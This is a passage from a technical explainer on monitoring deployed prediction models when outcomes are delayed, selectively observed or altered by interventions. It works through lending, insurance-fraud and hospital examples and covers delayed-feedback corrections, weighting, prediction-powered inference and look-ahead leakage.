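Here p(x) is the probability that a user with features x eventually converts, and 1/λ(x) is the average delay for those who do. The first term, 1 − p(x), is the probability that the user never converts. The second is the probability that the user will convert but has not done so yet. Dividing the second term by the sum gives the probability that a user who has not yet converted still will. If the conversion probability is 20% and the average delay is five days, this probability falls to 8.4% after five days without a conversion and 1.2% after fifteen.

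Such a model is hard to fit because nobody knows which pending users will convert. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) use the current model to estimate each pending user's chance of converting, then refit the model with those chances as partial outcomes. They repeat both steps until the estimates settle.

Chapelle's formula assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a user who will eventually convert has the same chance of converting each day until they do. This assumption would fit the lender's defaults poorly. If 20% of defaults occur in the first three months, an exponential curve implies that only 59% occur within twelve. Yoshikawa and Imai dropped the assumption and estimated the shape of the delay curve from the data. Their curve can differ with the advertisement and the user.

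Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, corrected for late conversions without modelling the delay curve directly. They treated a past date as the end of their data, checked which apparent non-converters at that date had since converted, and trained models to recognise such cases. When training the conversion model on current data, they gave more weight to the kinds of conversion that usually arrive late, and less to pending clicks that might still convert.

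In *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the same pretend deadline but corrected the outcomes instead of the weights. A pending click with a 30% chance of converting counts as 0.3 of a conversion and 0.7 of a non-conversion. They trained models on three weeks of advertising data from Criteo and tested them against true outcomes. The table shows their results for a simple neural network. Log loss measures error and penalises confident mistakes heavily, and lower is better.

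| Treatment of pending clicks in training | AUC | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as non-conversions | 0.8208 | 0.4505 |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.8264 | 0.4378 |
| Yasui and colleagues' weights | 0.8335 | 0.4178 |
| Wang and colleagues' corrected outcomes | 0.8403 | 0.4104 |
| Use true outcomes, unavailable in practice | 0.8441 | 0.4025 |

Correcting the outcomes recovered more than 80% of the loss caused by delay. Setting the pretend deadline about a week before the real one worked best. A shorter gap left more late conversions mislabelled, and a longer gap made the correction model learn from older clicks.

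These experiments were about training a model, but a monitor can use the same correction to estimate the error of a model already in use. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they chose their settings using corrected outcomes, because in practice the true outcomes would not yet have arrived.

Another approach is to split the prediction by time. Gao and Yang (*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*, 2022) trained separate models for windows such as day 1, day 2, days 3–7 and days 8–30 after a click, and added their predictions together. Each model learns only from clicks whose window has closed, so its outcomes are complete. In their data, 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and 20% after the first week, so most of the prediction could rely on recent outcomes. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also gave each later model the number of conversions that had already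 occurred. *MTL-MHOL* still used time windows in November 2026.

The lender could do the same with quarters of a loan's life. On 31 December 2026, it could check predictions for months 1–3 on the August loans, months 4–6 on the May loans, months 7–9 on the February loans and months 10–12 on the November 2025 loans. If new borrowers were defaulting unusually early, the lender would find out after four months, but it would still take thirteen months to detect a problem with late defaults.

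### Counting pending cases with probabilities

Prati and de Faria keep a running confusion matrix, the table of flagged and unflagged cases with each outcome, and fill the gaps with probabilities until the outcomes arrive. In terms of loans, their algorithm works like this:

1. When a loan is made, convert the model's score into a calibrated probability of default, using a calibration map fitted to the outcomes that have arrived so far.
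2. Add the loan to the matrix in fractions. A flagged loan with a 25% probability adds 0.25 to the flagged defaulters and 0.75 to the flagged repayers.
3. Store these fractions with the loan.
4. When the outcome arrives, subtract the stored fractions and add the true outcome, both multiplied by the loan's current weight in the average.
5. Stop waiting when the loan has left the window or, under exponential fading, when its weight has become negligible.

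The fractions have to be stored because the calibration map changes as outcomes come in. If they were recalculated later, the amount subtracted could differ from the amount originally added.

In a new cohort, the 960 flagged loans have an average predicted default probability of 25%, which gives 240 expected defaulters. The other 9,040 loans average 1.77%, which gives another 160. The estimated recall is therefore 240 of 400, or 60%, before any outcomes arrive. This estimate will be right only if the model's probabilities are still calibrated.

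The error from pending cases is the weighted sum of the differences between their true outcomes and the stored probabilities. It averages zero if the probabilities are calibrated and if, among cases with the same score and decision, those with missing outcomes are no different from the rest. Loans don't meet the second condition, because defaults are recorded before repayments. Suppose 10,000 borrowers each have a 4% risk of default, so 400 defaults are expected. After three months, the matrix contains 80 actual defaulters and 9,920 pending loans at 4% each, which brings the expected total to 477. The lender can fix this by lowering the stored probabilities as borrowers keep paying. At about 3.2% each, the pending loans add about 320 expected defaults, which brings the total back to 400.

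### How well the interim estimates worked

Prati and de Faria tested the method on a simulated stream of 2,000 credit decisions. In most versions, the outcomes of flagged cases stayed hidden, except for a random 10% that someone checked. The table compares the average error in recall, in percentage points, from using known outcomes alone and from filling the gaps with calibrated probabilities. Positive cases are those with the bad outcome.

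| Why outcomes were missing | Known outcomes only | With probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar delays for all cases | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Few flagged cases checked | −43.4 | +1.3 |
| Few flagged cases checked, positives more often | −27.7 | +3.1 |
| Longer delays for positives | −0.3 | +5.5 |
| Longer delays for positives, few flagged cases checked | −43.8 | +9.4 |

When delays were similar for all cases, they were short compared with the period being averaged, so there was little bias to remove. The probabilities still reduced the estimate's standard deviation from 5.2 to 3.7 points. They helped most when flagged cases were rarely checked, because the known outcomes alone then left out most of the positives the model had caught.

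When positives took longer to confirm but every case was eventually checked, the correction made the recall estimate worse. Most pending cases were then positives, but the correction counted an unflagged positive with a low score mainly as a negative, so the estimate left out more of the model's misses than of the positives it caught. When both problems were present, the correction removed 79% of the error.

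In this simulation, the stand-in probabilities were the true ones plus some noise, so they were better than a real lender could expect. Prati and de Faria also tried deliberately miscalibrated probabilities. With no delay and few flagged cases checked, each extra point of calibration error added about a third of a point of error in recall.

Raw scores from a real model can be much worse substitutes for hidden outcomes. In a card fraud experiment, using them this way gave an F1 score of 0.95 when the true value was 0.01. The model had flagged all the hidden transactions, so its scores agreed with its decisions. On airline data, where each flight's scheduled length determined how late its outcome arrived, the raw probabilities overstated accuracy by nine points, and using them to fill in missing outcomes raised the accuracy estimate by almost as much.

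Even with calibration, the results on real data were mixed. Prati and de Faria used the fraud data and a set of network-attack records, with simulated delays and checks on only 10% of flagged cases. The correction cut the error in estimated fraud recall from 43 points to one when there was no delay, but when delays averaged 300 transactions, it still underestimated recall by 14 points and F1 by about two-thirds.

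On the network data, the correction brought recall to within half a point of its true value, with or without delay. But it put precision about nine points too low, although known outcomes alone gave almost exactly the right figure. In one run examined more closely, the flagged cases with hidden outcomes had an average estimated attack probability of 86%, but 96% of them were attacks. A monitor that uses this method should therefore show the figure from known outcomes next to the corrected one.

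The correction can no longer check the model when the delay is longer than the window. Every case then leaves the window before its outcome arrives, and the matrix contains only calibrated guesses. In a simulation with a 100-case window and an average delay of 150 cases, the error in recall was still only 0.8 points, but the simulation was designed so that the stand-in probabilities were nearly correct. For the lender, a nine-month window would contain no complete cohorts. If the model stopped recognising risky borrowers, their low scores would also lower the expected number of missed defaulters, and the estimated recall could stay near 60%.

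An 18-month window would include five complete cohorts, but the other thirteen would still depend largely on probabilities. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting the share of each figure that comes from confirmed cases, and not presenting the figure as a measurement when that share is zero.

### Early outcomes may be easier to predict

Recall measured on early outcomes can be too high even if those outcomes are all correct. Wang and colleagues sorted the conversions in their test data by delay into five equal groups and tested models on each group together with all the non-converters. Even the model trained on true outcomes did worse on the groups with longer delays. Its training data had no missing outcomes that could explain this, so the late conversions were themselves harder to predict.

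Early results can also make the worse model look better. On the group with the quickest conversions, the model that had treated pending clicks as non-conversions beat the one trained on true outcomes, although it was clearly worse overall.

Corrections are also weakest for the slow cases. Wang and colleagues' correction model had an AUC of 0.87 when separating the fastest hidden conversions from true non-conversions, but only 0.78 for the slowest. Part of the drop may come from the model's training data, in which conversions after the real deadline counted as non-conversions.

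Early outcomes may also over-represent some groups. In the Criteo data that Yasui and colleagues studied, 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks. The delay varied between campaigns, so a check after one day would mostly test the model on campaigns with fast conversions.

The lender can allow for this by comparing cohorts at the same age. If recall among three-month defaulters is usually 75%, 75% in August is normal, even though recall over the full year is 60%. Recall of 60% in August would be a warning sign. With 90 defaulters, chance can move the estimate by about nine points either way, so a fall smaller than that could easily be noise.

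### Using an earlier outcome instead

Besides the three-month default rate already discussed, the lender could use missed first payments as an early substitute. Neither measure needs a projection, because the lender can measure each one completely once its shorter period ends. If reporting takes a month, data on missed first payments would be available two months after the end of the month in which the loans were made.

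The lender should first check how well the substitute predicts default in matured cohorts. Suppose 500 borrowers in a typical cohort miss their first payment and 150 of them later default. Their default rate is 30%, compared with 2.6% for everyone else, so a missed first payment is useful evidence. But 250 of the 400 defaulters made their first payment on time, and a test based on missed payments does not measure whether the model can identify them.

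Badanidiyuru and colleagues used early conversions to predict later ones because they found that the numbers of conversions in different periods after a click were highly correlated. Their users could buy repeatedly, but a borrower in this example defaults only once. The lender would therefore have to measure how early defaults relate to later ones in its own data, and keep measuring this as each cohort matures.

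The link between early and final outcomes can break for reasons unrelated to the model. A fault in the payment system might make thousands of reliable borrowers miss their first payment, and the model would seem to have failed to flag them as risky. If a large employer announced its closure, as in the earlier example of concept drift, its workers would keep paying until they lost their jobs, so the early figures would look normal even though the risk of default within the year had already risen.

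## What if outcomes are seen for only some cases, or change because of the model?

The lender will eventually learn whether each of its August borrowers defaults, but it will never learn whether the applicants it refused that month would have repaid. Insurers have a similar gap, because a fraudulent claim that nobody investigates usually goes into the records as genuine. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that people see only when an earlier decision allows it.

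Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and investigates only those its fraud model flags. Fraudsters then switch to a method the model does not detect.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged and investigated | 400 | 200 |
| Frauds among them | 120 | 100 |
| Frauds among the other claims | 80 | 300 |
| Precision | 30% | 50% |
| Recall | 60% | 25% |
| Share of all claims classified wrongly | 3.6% | 4.0% |

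The insurer can calculate only precision, which has improved. It can't see that the model now misses three-quarters of the frauds and makes more mistakes overall, because nobody examined the claims that would show this.

### Giving audited cases more weight

The lender could estimate how often refused applicants would default by lending to a few of them at random. Say 12,000 people apply in a month and the model recommends refusing 2,000. The lender lends to the other 10,000 as usual, and to a random 5% of the 2,000, or 100 people. Thirteen months later, 400 of the 10,000 and 20 of the 100 have defaulted.

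Adding the two groups together gives a default rate of 420 in 10,100, or 4.2%. This is too low, because the 100 audited applicants stand for 2,000. Inverse-probability weighting corrects it by dividing each observed result by the chance of observing it:

average loss = (1/N) Σ (Oᵢ/πᵢ) × lossᵢ

Here N is the number of applicants, Oᵢ is 1 if the lender sees the outcome and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability of seeing it. The loss can be any score for a single case, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. To estimate the default rate, the lender replaces the loss with 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Each ordinary loan has π = 1 and counts once, while each audited loan has π = 0.05 and counts 20 times. The estimate is 400 + 20 × 20 = 800 defaulters among 12,000 applicants, or 6.7%.

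Large weights make the estimate noisy. Each extra default among the 100 audited loans adds 20 to the estimated total, and the 95% range for the number of defaulters among the refused applicants runs from about 240 to 560. The lender also has to make 100 loans a month that it expects to be bad. An insurer can audit more cheaply, since it only has to pay an investigator.

Weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of being observed, which statisticians call positivity. If the lender excludes recently bankrupt applicants even from its random loans, it has no results from them to weight, and its estimate covers only the other applicants.

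Without a random audit, the lender would have to estimate the probabilities from its past decisions. That works only if its records contain every factor that affected both the decision and the risk. If loan officers turned down people who sounded evasive on the phone, the refused applicants were probably riskier than accepted ones with identical files. Filling in missing outcomes with calibrated probabilities, as Prati and de Faria do, has the same weakness. A random audit avoids it because the lender sets the probabilities itself.

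### Selective outcomes in a changing population

An organisation may see outcomes for only some cases and have input drift at the same time. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) considers a hospital that wants to know how a model built at another hospital will perform on its own patients. The hospital where the model was built has outcomes only for patients its doctors chose to test, and the second hospital has no outcomes yet.

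They multiply two weights. One is 1/π, as before. The other is the ratio of how common such patients are in the new hospital to how common they are in the old one. For example, suppose the old hospital has 1,000 patients, the new one has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and the model makes more mistakes on older ones:

| | Younger | Older |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in the old hospital | 800 | 200 |
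| Patients tested | 640 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions among those tested | 64 | 24 |
| Weight for testing | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Weight for the new population | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Combined weight | 0.78 | 6.25 |
| Weighted wrong predictions | 50 | 150 |

Among the tested patients alone, the error rate is 88 in 720, or 12%. The weighted rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, which is what the new hospital should expect.

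To reduce the noise from large weights, Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the loss from a patient's characteristics. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients, then use the weighted cases only to correct its remaining errors. This estimator is called doubly robust because good loss predictions can make up for poor weights, and vice versa.

They tried the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. In one experiment they kept the real patients but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Older patients were at higher risk and were less likely to have an outcome on record. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the change in patients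 overstated the error, and the overstatement grew as testing became more selective. Correcting only for selective testing worked when the patients had not changed, but was biased at the other three hospitals.

The advantage was smaller in total error, which includes random variation. Correcting only for the change in patients did about as well at one hospital, as did correcting only for selective testing at another. At the third, the ranges were too wide to tell which method was best.

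Ulichney and Coston then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a marker of heart strain, the combined method estimated a much higher error at two of the hospitals than the estimate based on tested patients at the original hospital. Nobody knows the results for untested patients, so the experiment shows that the choice of method affects the estimate, but it can't show which estimate was right.

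All the methods became biased in simulations where doctors chose whom to test using information missing from the records, or where the relation between inputs and outcomes differed between populations (concept drift). The lender could therefore use the method to estimate how the model should perform on a new mix of applicants if risk still depends on the inputs as it used to, but not to check whether it still does.

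### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

A useful model can also look less accurate because people act on its warnings. Suppose a hospital's model warns doctors about 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the warnings, 40 of these patients and 20 of the other 900 would have had a serious complication. The warnings lead the doctors to treat 75 more patients, which prevents 30 complications. Those 30 correct warnings are then recorded as false alarms.

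| | Without the model | As recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complications among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |
| Recall | 67% | 33% |
| Specificity | 93.6% | 90.7% |

The model looks worse as the doctors prevent more complications. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn that a hospital could respond by changing or abandoning a model that works. The lender would have the same problem if it phoned flagged borrowers and agreed lower payments with them. But if it charged them more interest, it might push some of them into default and make the model look more accurate than it was.

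One remedy is to check only the patients whom nobody treated, since their outcomes are unaltered. Their overall error rate would still mislead, because most of them had low predicted risks. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore monitor calibration among the untreated patients instead. This is valid under either of two assumptions:

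- Among patients with the same prediction and other recorded characteristics, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
- Doctors do use unrecorded information, but the resulting gap in risk between untreated patients and all patients with the same prediction stays constant. If the untreated group has always had complications 25% of the time and the rate rises to 35%, the ten-point change is real even though neither rate is right for all patients.

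The second assumption fails if doctors lose trust in the model and start relying more on their own judgement. In the worst case that Feng and her co-authors simulated, this happened just as the model began to fail, and the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

Trusting the model too much can also delay detection. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the change mainly affected high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. When the change affected low-risk patients just as much, the doctors' trust made little difference to detection time.

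The same team replayed the method on records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. The simulated monitoring began in December 2019, showed signs of a change from May 2020, and raised an alarm late that year. The pandemic had altered the mix of patients, and the hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm could not identify the cause. The method assumes that outcomes are known at once, which is nearly true of nausea. For slower outcomes, the wait for each outcome would add to the time before an alarm.

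Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. A monitoring method that ignored the effect of these appointments raised the fastest alarms when risk rose for everyone, partly because the appointments had already lowered the recorded precision, but it was among the slowest methods in some other cases.

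The most sensitive method that allowed for the appointments looked for any group of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, but its alarms may come from one small group or from poor calibration that was there from the start. Assigning appointments at random, with known probabilities, sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without one, because ordinary care left more patients without an appointment than random assignment did.

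### Estimating what the model prevented

These methods test whether performance has changed, but do not estimate the model's current precision or recall. Ansari and colleagues do, by adding back the events that the model prevented. If E is the number prevented as a share of all patients:

corrected precision = recorded precision + E / share of patients flagged

corrected recall = 1 − unflagged events / (recorded events + E)

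In the last formula, both kinds of event are also shares of all patients. In the hospital example, E is 3% and the model flags 10% of patients. The corrected precision is therefore 10% + 3%/10% = 40%, and the corrected recall is 1 − 2%/(3% + 3%) = 67%, both of which match the true values.

The hospital can't observe E directly. Suppose doctors treated 5% of patients before deployment and 12.5% afterwards, and treatment lowered treated patients' risk by 40 percentage points in both periods. Then E = 12.5% × 0.4 − 5% × 0.4 = 3%. The result depends heavily on the assumed treatment effect. If the hospital assumed a reduction of only 20 points, it would estimate the precision at 25% instead of 40%.

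In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, a 16-percentage-point rise in the probability of treatment made recorded recall about 40% lower than its true value and recorded precision about 65% lower. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. But the method needs a good estimate of the treatment effect, and if that estimate comes from ordinary records, nobody can fully test whether it leaves out some reason why doctors treated certain patients. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its warnings, but a doctor who sees a 9% risk may well act on it even if the warning threshold is 10%.

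Random assignment removes most of this uncertainty. It is especially useful when staff would otherwise follow a fixed rule, such as phoning every patient with a score above 10, because then no high-scoring patients go without a call and weighting is impossible. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used a trial of 1,518 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre, which had phoned a random 58% of them after they went home. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than its existing score.

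The patients who received no call provide an unbiased test, but using only them discards more than half the data. Chen and colleagues also included the patients who were called, in two ways. They estimated each patient's risk without a call and weighted the patients by it, and separately they adjusted the recorded outcomes for the estimated effect of the calls. They then averaged the two results. The standard test needed more than 1,000 patients for an 80% chance of confirming that the newer model was better, while the new method needed 200. The size of this reduction depends on how well the evaluator can estimate the risks and the effect of the calls.

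Ansari and colleagues object to permanently withholding a model's warnings from randomly chosen patients, because this could harm them once the warnings are part of normal care. The lender has less reason to worry about harm, so it could leave a random 5% of flagged borrowers without a call and give each a weight of 20, although it would still wait 13 months for the results.

### Buying fresh outcomes with random audits

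Some outcomes already exist before anyone observes them, and an organisation can pay to discover them early. A claim is fraudulent or genuine on the day it arrives, so an insurer that investigates 200 randomly chosen claims this week can measure how well its model is working now. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate, but prediction-powered inference makes it more precise by also using predicted outcomes for all the other claims.

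The guesses might come from a second model or a quick reading by a clerk. The proxy loss of a case is the loss that the deployed model would have if the guess were right. For any case:

true loss = proxy loss + (true loss − proxy loss)

The same is true of averages. The insurer can calculate the average proxy loss for every claim, and it can estimate the average difference from the audited ones:

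estimated loss = mean proxy loss over all cases + mean (true loss − proxy loss) over audited cases

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) notes that survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator, to estimate an average. It is unbiased however bad the guesses are, because a random audit measures their average error without bias.

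Suppose the proxy gives the model an error rate of 8% over all 10,000 claims. Among the 200 audited claims, the proxy shows 14 errors (7%) and investigators find 20 (10%). The proxy is therefore 3 points too low, and the corrected estimate for all claims is 8% + 3% = 11%. The audits alone would give 10%, but the audited claims seem to have been slightly easier than average, since the proxy's error rate is lower for them than for the full set.

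The 95% range depends on how much the proxy and the investigators disagree about individual claims:

estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the proxy loss/N)

Here n is the number of audits and N is the number of cases with a proxy. If the investigators found 8 errors that the proxy missed and rejected 2 that it counted, the range is 11% ± 3.1 points. The audits alone give 10% ± 4.2 points, and the investigators would have to audit about 350 claims to get a range as narrow as the first.

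A poor proxy makes the estimate less precise. If all 14 errors it counted were false and it had missed all 20 real ones, the correction would still be 3 points, but the range would grow to ± 5.7, wider than with the audits alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the proxy loss by a number λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and 1 gives the original estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the audits alone.

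The audited claims must come from the same population as the rest. If the insurer investigates every flagged claim and 5% of the others, it has to weight the differences for the unflagged claims by 20. If it investigates only flagged claims, it learns how wrong the proxy is for those claims but not for the others.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeat the calculation in every monitoring period, using a λ chosen only from earlier periods. Their method requires at least a few true outcomes in each period, but no assumption about the quality of the proxy. In tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications, it was more accurate than existing methods and raised alarms sooner.

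They allow the deployed model to supply the guesses, but this doesn't always help. If the insurer used its model's yes-or-no decisions as the guessed outcomes, every proxy loss would be zero and the estimate would depend entirely on the audits.

Zhang and colleagues also track the average loss since monitoring began, which responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate was 8% for a year and then rose to 14%, the average after three more months would be only 9.2%.

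### Deciding when to spend the audit budget

An insurer that can afford to investigate 1% of its claims could check every hundredth one. If the model failed just after a check, the next 99 claims would provide no new outcomes. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proved that no clever timing based only on past audit results can avoid this cost. When audits are scarce and false alarms must be very rare, the worst-case delay, counted in cases, is at least roughly:

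ln(A)/h + 1/b

A is larger when false alarms must be rarer, h is the average evidence from one outcome that the error rate has passed its limit, and b is the share of cases audited in normal conditions. The first term applies even if the insurer audits every case, and the second is the wait for the next audit.

Checking the inputs requires no audits and can shorten this wait. In Cao's method, a change in the inputs triggers intensive auditing, but only the audited outcomes can raise an alarm, because input drift is often harmless. Cao trained an income model on Californian census data and applied it to Washington, DC and South Dakota. The average inputs in the two places differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

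Cao compared this method with three that used only past results to time their audits. In two tasks based on census data, with budgets between 0.2% and 1%, even the fastest of the three took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect harmful changes that also affected the inputs. The gap was largest with the smallest budgets.

The input-triggered method did badly when the error rate rose but the inputs stayed the same. In 500 runs of the hardest test, it never detected the problem within 200,000 cases. A method that relied on past audits failed in only 2 runs, and a hybrid that split the budget between the two failed in 49. The hybrid was also nearly as fast as the input-triggered method when the inputs changed, so it is probably the better default for anyone who can't predict how their model will fail.

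A change in inputs can trigger many audits even when it does the model no harm. In Washington, where the model had improved, the input trigger led to requests for more than 99.7% of all outcomes. The budget had limited auditing only while the inputs looked like California's. After a similar change, an insurer with 10,000 claims a month and a 1% budget would have planned for 100 investigations but need almost 10,000. It would have to cap the number and accept slower detection.

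### Outcomes that nobody can buy yet

On 31 December 2026, an investigator could check whether the August borrowers had stated their incomes correctly, or find a default that the lender had failed to record. But the investigator couldn't find out whether a borrower who is still paying will default in June 2027, because that is still in the future.

The lender could combine a proxy for its December 2026 loans with a correction from November 2025, its newest matured cohort. If the proxy loss is 8% now and was 3 points too low then, the estimate for December is 11%. But the audited and unaudited loans now come from different periods, so the formula no longer guarantees an unbiased answer. If a new kind of borrower has started to default and the proxy doesn't capture the change, the true figure could be 15% while the estimate stays at 11%.

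## How does later information leak into an estimate, and how is it kept out?

Before the lender relies on a monitor, it will want to know whether the monitor would have caught past failures. Suppose the model stopped working for loans made in January 2025. In December 2026 an analyst calculates recall for each month's loans, sees the fall in January 2025, and concludes that the monitor would have raised an alarm that month. But the January loans did not mature until the end of February 2026, so the real alarm would have come 13 months later. This look-ahead leakage makes the monitor seem to warn much earlier than it can.

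Epidemiologists make the same mistake when they look for early signs of a rise in hospital admissions, such as internet searches or traces of a virus in sewage. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many studies show only that one series moves before another in the finished data. If an indicator moves two weeks before admissions but takes a week to reach the analysts, it gives them one week's warning.

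### Looking up a value as of a date

Suppose the lender's monitor uses the local unemployment rate, which a statistics office publishes about three weeks after each month ends and revises two months later.

| Month (event time) | First published (availability time) | First figure | Revised on | Revised figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 4.8% | 20 March 2026 | 5.1% |
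| January 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 4.9% | 20 April 2026 | 5.3% |
| February 2026 | 20 March 2026 | 5.0% | 20 May 2026 | 5.6% |
| March 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 5.2% | 20 June 2026 | 5.9% |

To find the latest unemployment rate for an estimate dated 31 March 2026, the lender should:

1. Discard every figure that became available after 31 March.
2. For each month, keep the newest version that remains.
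3. Take the latest month.

This gives 5.0%, the first figure for February. Database engineers call this a point-in-time join. An ordinary join matches on the month alone and returns today's figure for March, 5.9%, although nobody had published a March figure by then. An analyst who allowed for the publication date but used today's table would get 5.6% for February, which is also wrong.

Always using the first published figures would also be a mistake. By 31 March the office had already revised December's rate to 5.1%, so the lender should calculate the change since December from the revised rate.

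If the monitor warns when unemployment passes 5.5%, a test on today's table would show a warning at the end of February, but no published figure passed 5.5% until 20 May.

A point-in-time join is possible only if the database keeps old versions. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes COVIDcast, a database that stores each observation with the date of the events and the date the figure was issued, and adds a new row whenever the figure changes. By default it returns the newest version, which suits most users, but anyone testing a forecast has to request the version that was available when the forecast was made.

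### Event dates and recording dates

Hospital records often carry dates that can be mistaken for the time the information became available. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the diagnosis codes that American hospitals use for billing and finalise only after a patient leaves. Models given only these codes, from 422,534 admissions at one hospital, predicted deaths during the same stay with an AUC of up to 0.976, which was better than published models that used the same data and many more kinds of information. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also used a code for a minor eye injury, perhaps because staff tend to record small problems when a patient is not in danger.

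Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published models that predicted events during a hospital stay. Thirty-seven of them used diagnosis codes from the same stay, despite warnings against this in the databases' documentation.

A flag that marks a condition as "present on admission" does not solve the problem, because coders add the flag afterwards too. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that the codes lack timestamps, so an analyst can't filter out the late ones. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the record system stored each item. The lender would need the same rule for a field such as "date of job loss" if its staff fill it in months later while chasing missed payments.

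### Revised figures

Revisions can change a series long after it is first published. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) shows a spike in reported case rates around Charlotte, North Carolina, that was not corrected until 19 October 2020. The correction lowered the spike and changed all the earlier values. A forecaster working on 18 October had to use the uncorrected figures, so a fair test of that forecast must use them too.

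The direction of a revision depends on the measure. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* notes that case counts typically rise as late reports arrive, but percentages can move either way. Similarly, the number of defaults in one of the lender's open cohorts can only grow, but the model's measured recall on that cohort can rise or fall.

When old versions of the data no longer exist, an analyst can imitate the delay by leaving out the most recent data. Mellor and colleagues cite a sewage study that left out the last four days to allow for processing. This does not reproduce revisions to the data, so the test may still be too favourable.

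McDonald and colleagues made an exception for Google searches about loss of smell or taste. In 2020, Google published these data at least a week late, but the team used them as if they had been available immediately, arguing that the delay was avoidable. The data improved forecasts when cases were rising. This is evidence of what prompt data could have offered, but forecasters at the time would have gained less.

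### Windows, scaling and calibration maps

A one-character mistake can cause a leak. In an example from *DataFlow* (Saggese and Smith, 2025), a programmer who wants the previous day's price writes "shift(-1)" instead of "shift(1)". The code then reads the next day's price, and nothing looks wrong until the system goes live.

Smoothing can also leak later information into an estimate. A centred three-month average for March includes data from April, while a trailing average uses only January to March. The trailing average avoids the leak but is slower to reflect changes.

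*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of different leaks by adding them one at a time to tests of stock-trading models on American and Chinese shares from 2016 to 2024. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility. The table shows the results for ridge regression, a simple linear model, with a five-day horizon.

| | US shares | Chinese shares |
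| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharpe ratio without leaks | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Added by windows that reach three days ahead | 19.43 | 21.70 |
| Added by using a full day's prices to trade at that day's opening | 21.65 | 26.16 |
| Added by scaling inputs with whole-period averages | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No real fund could sustain a Sharpe ratio near 20. Whole-period scaling also made little difference for most of the other models.

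For a drift monitor, though, whole-period scaling could matter a lot, and the leak can also make a good monitor look bad. Suppose a signal averages 10 for two years, with a standard deviation of 1, and then jumps to an average of 14 for a year. Compared with the first two years, 14 is four standard deviations above the mean. Over all three years, the mean is 11.3 and the standard deviation is 2.1, so 14 is only 1.25 standard deviations above. A monitor that raises an alarm at two standard deviations would catch the jump in real use but miss it in a test that scales the signal over all three years.

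The lender must also restrict the data it uses to fit a calibration map. For an estimate dated 31 December 2025, it may use only loans made through November 2024, the newest cohort that had matured by that date. If it uses every loan made by the end of 2025, it includes thirteen cohorts whose outcomes were still incomplete.

Suppose the default rate doubled to 8% for loans made from January 2025 on, while the model's scores stayed the same. A map fitted on the matured loans would still give an average probability of about 4%, but one fitted only on the 2025 loans would give 8%. With the second map, the monitor would appear to have measured the doubling before any affected cohort had matured. The lender should apply the same cut-off to anything else it estimates from outcomes, such as maturation curves and weights for missing outcomes.

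### Choosing cases and settings with hindsight

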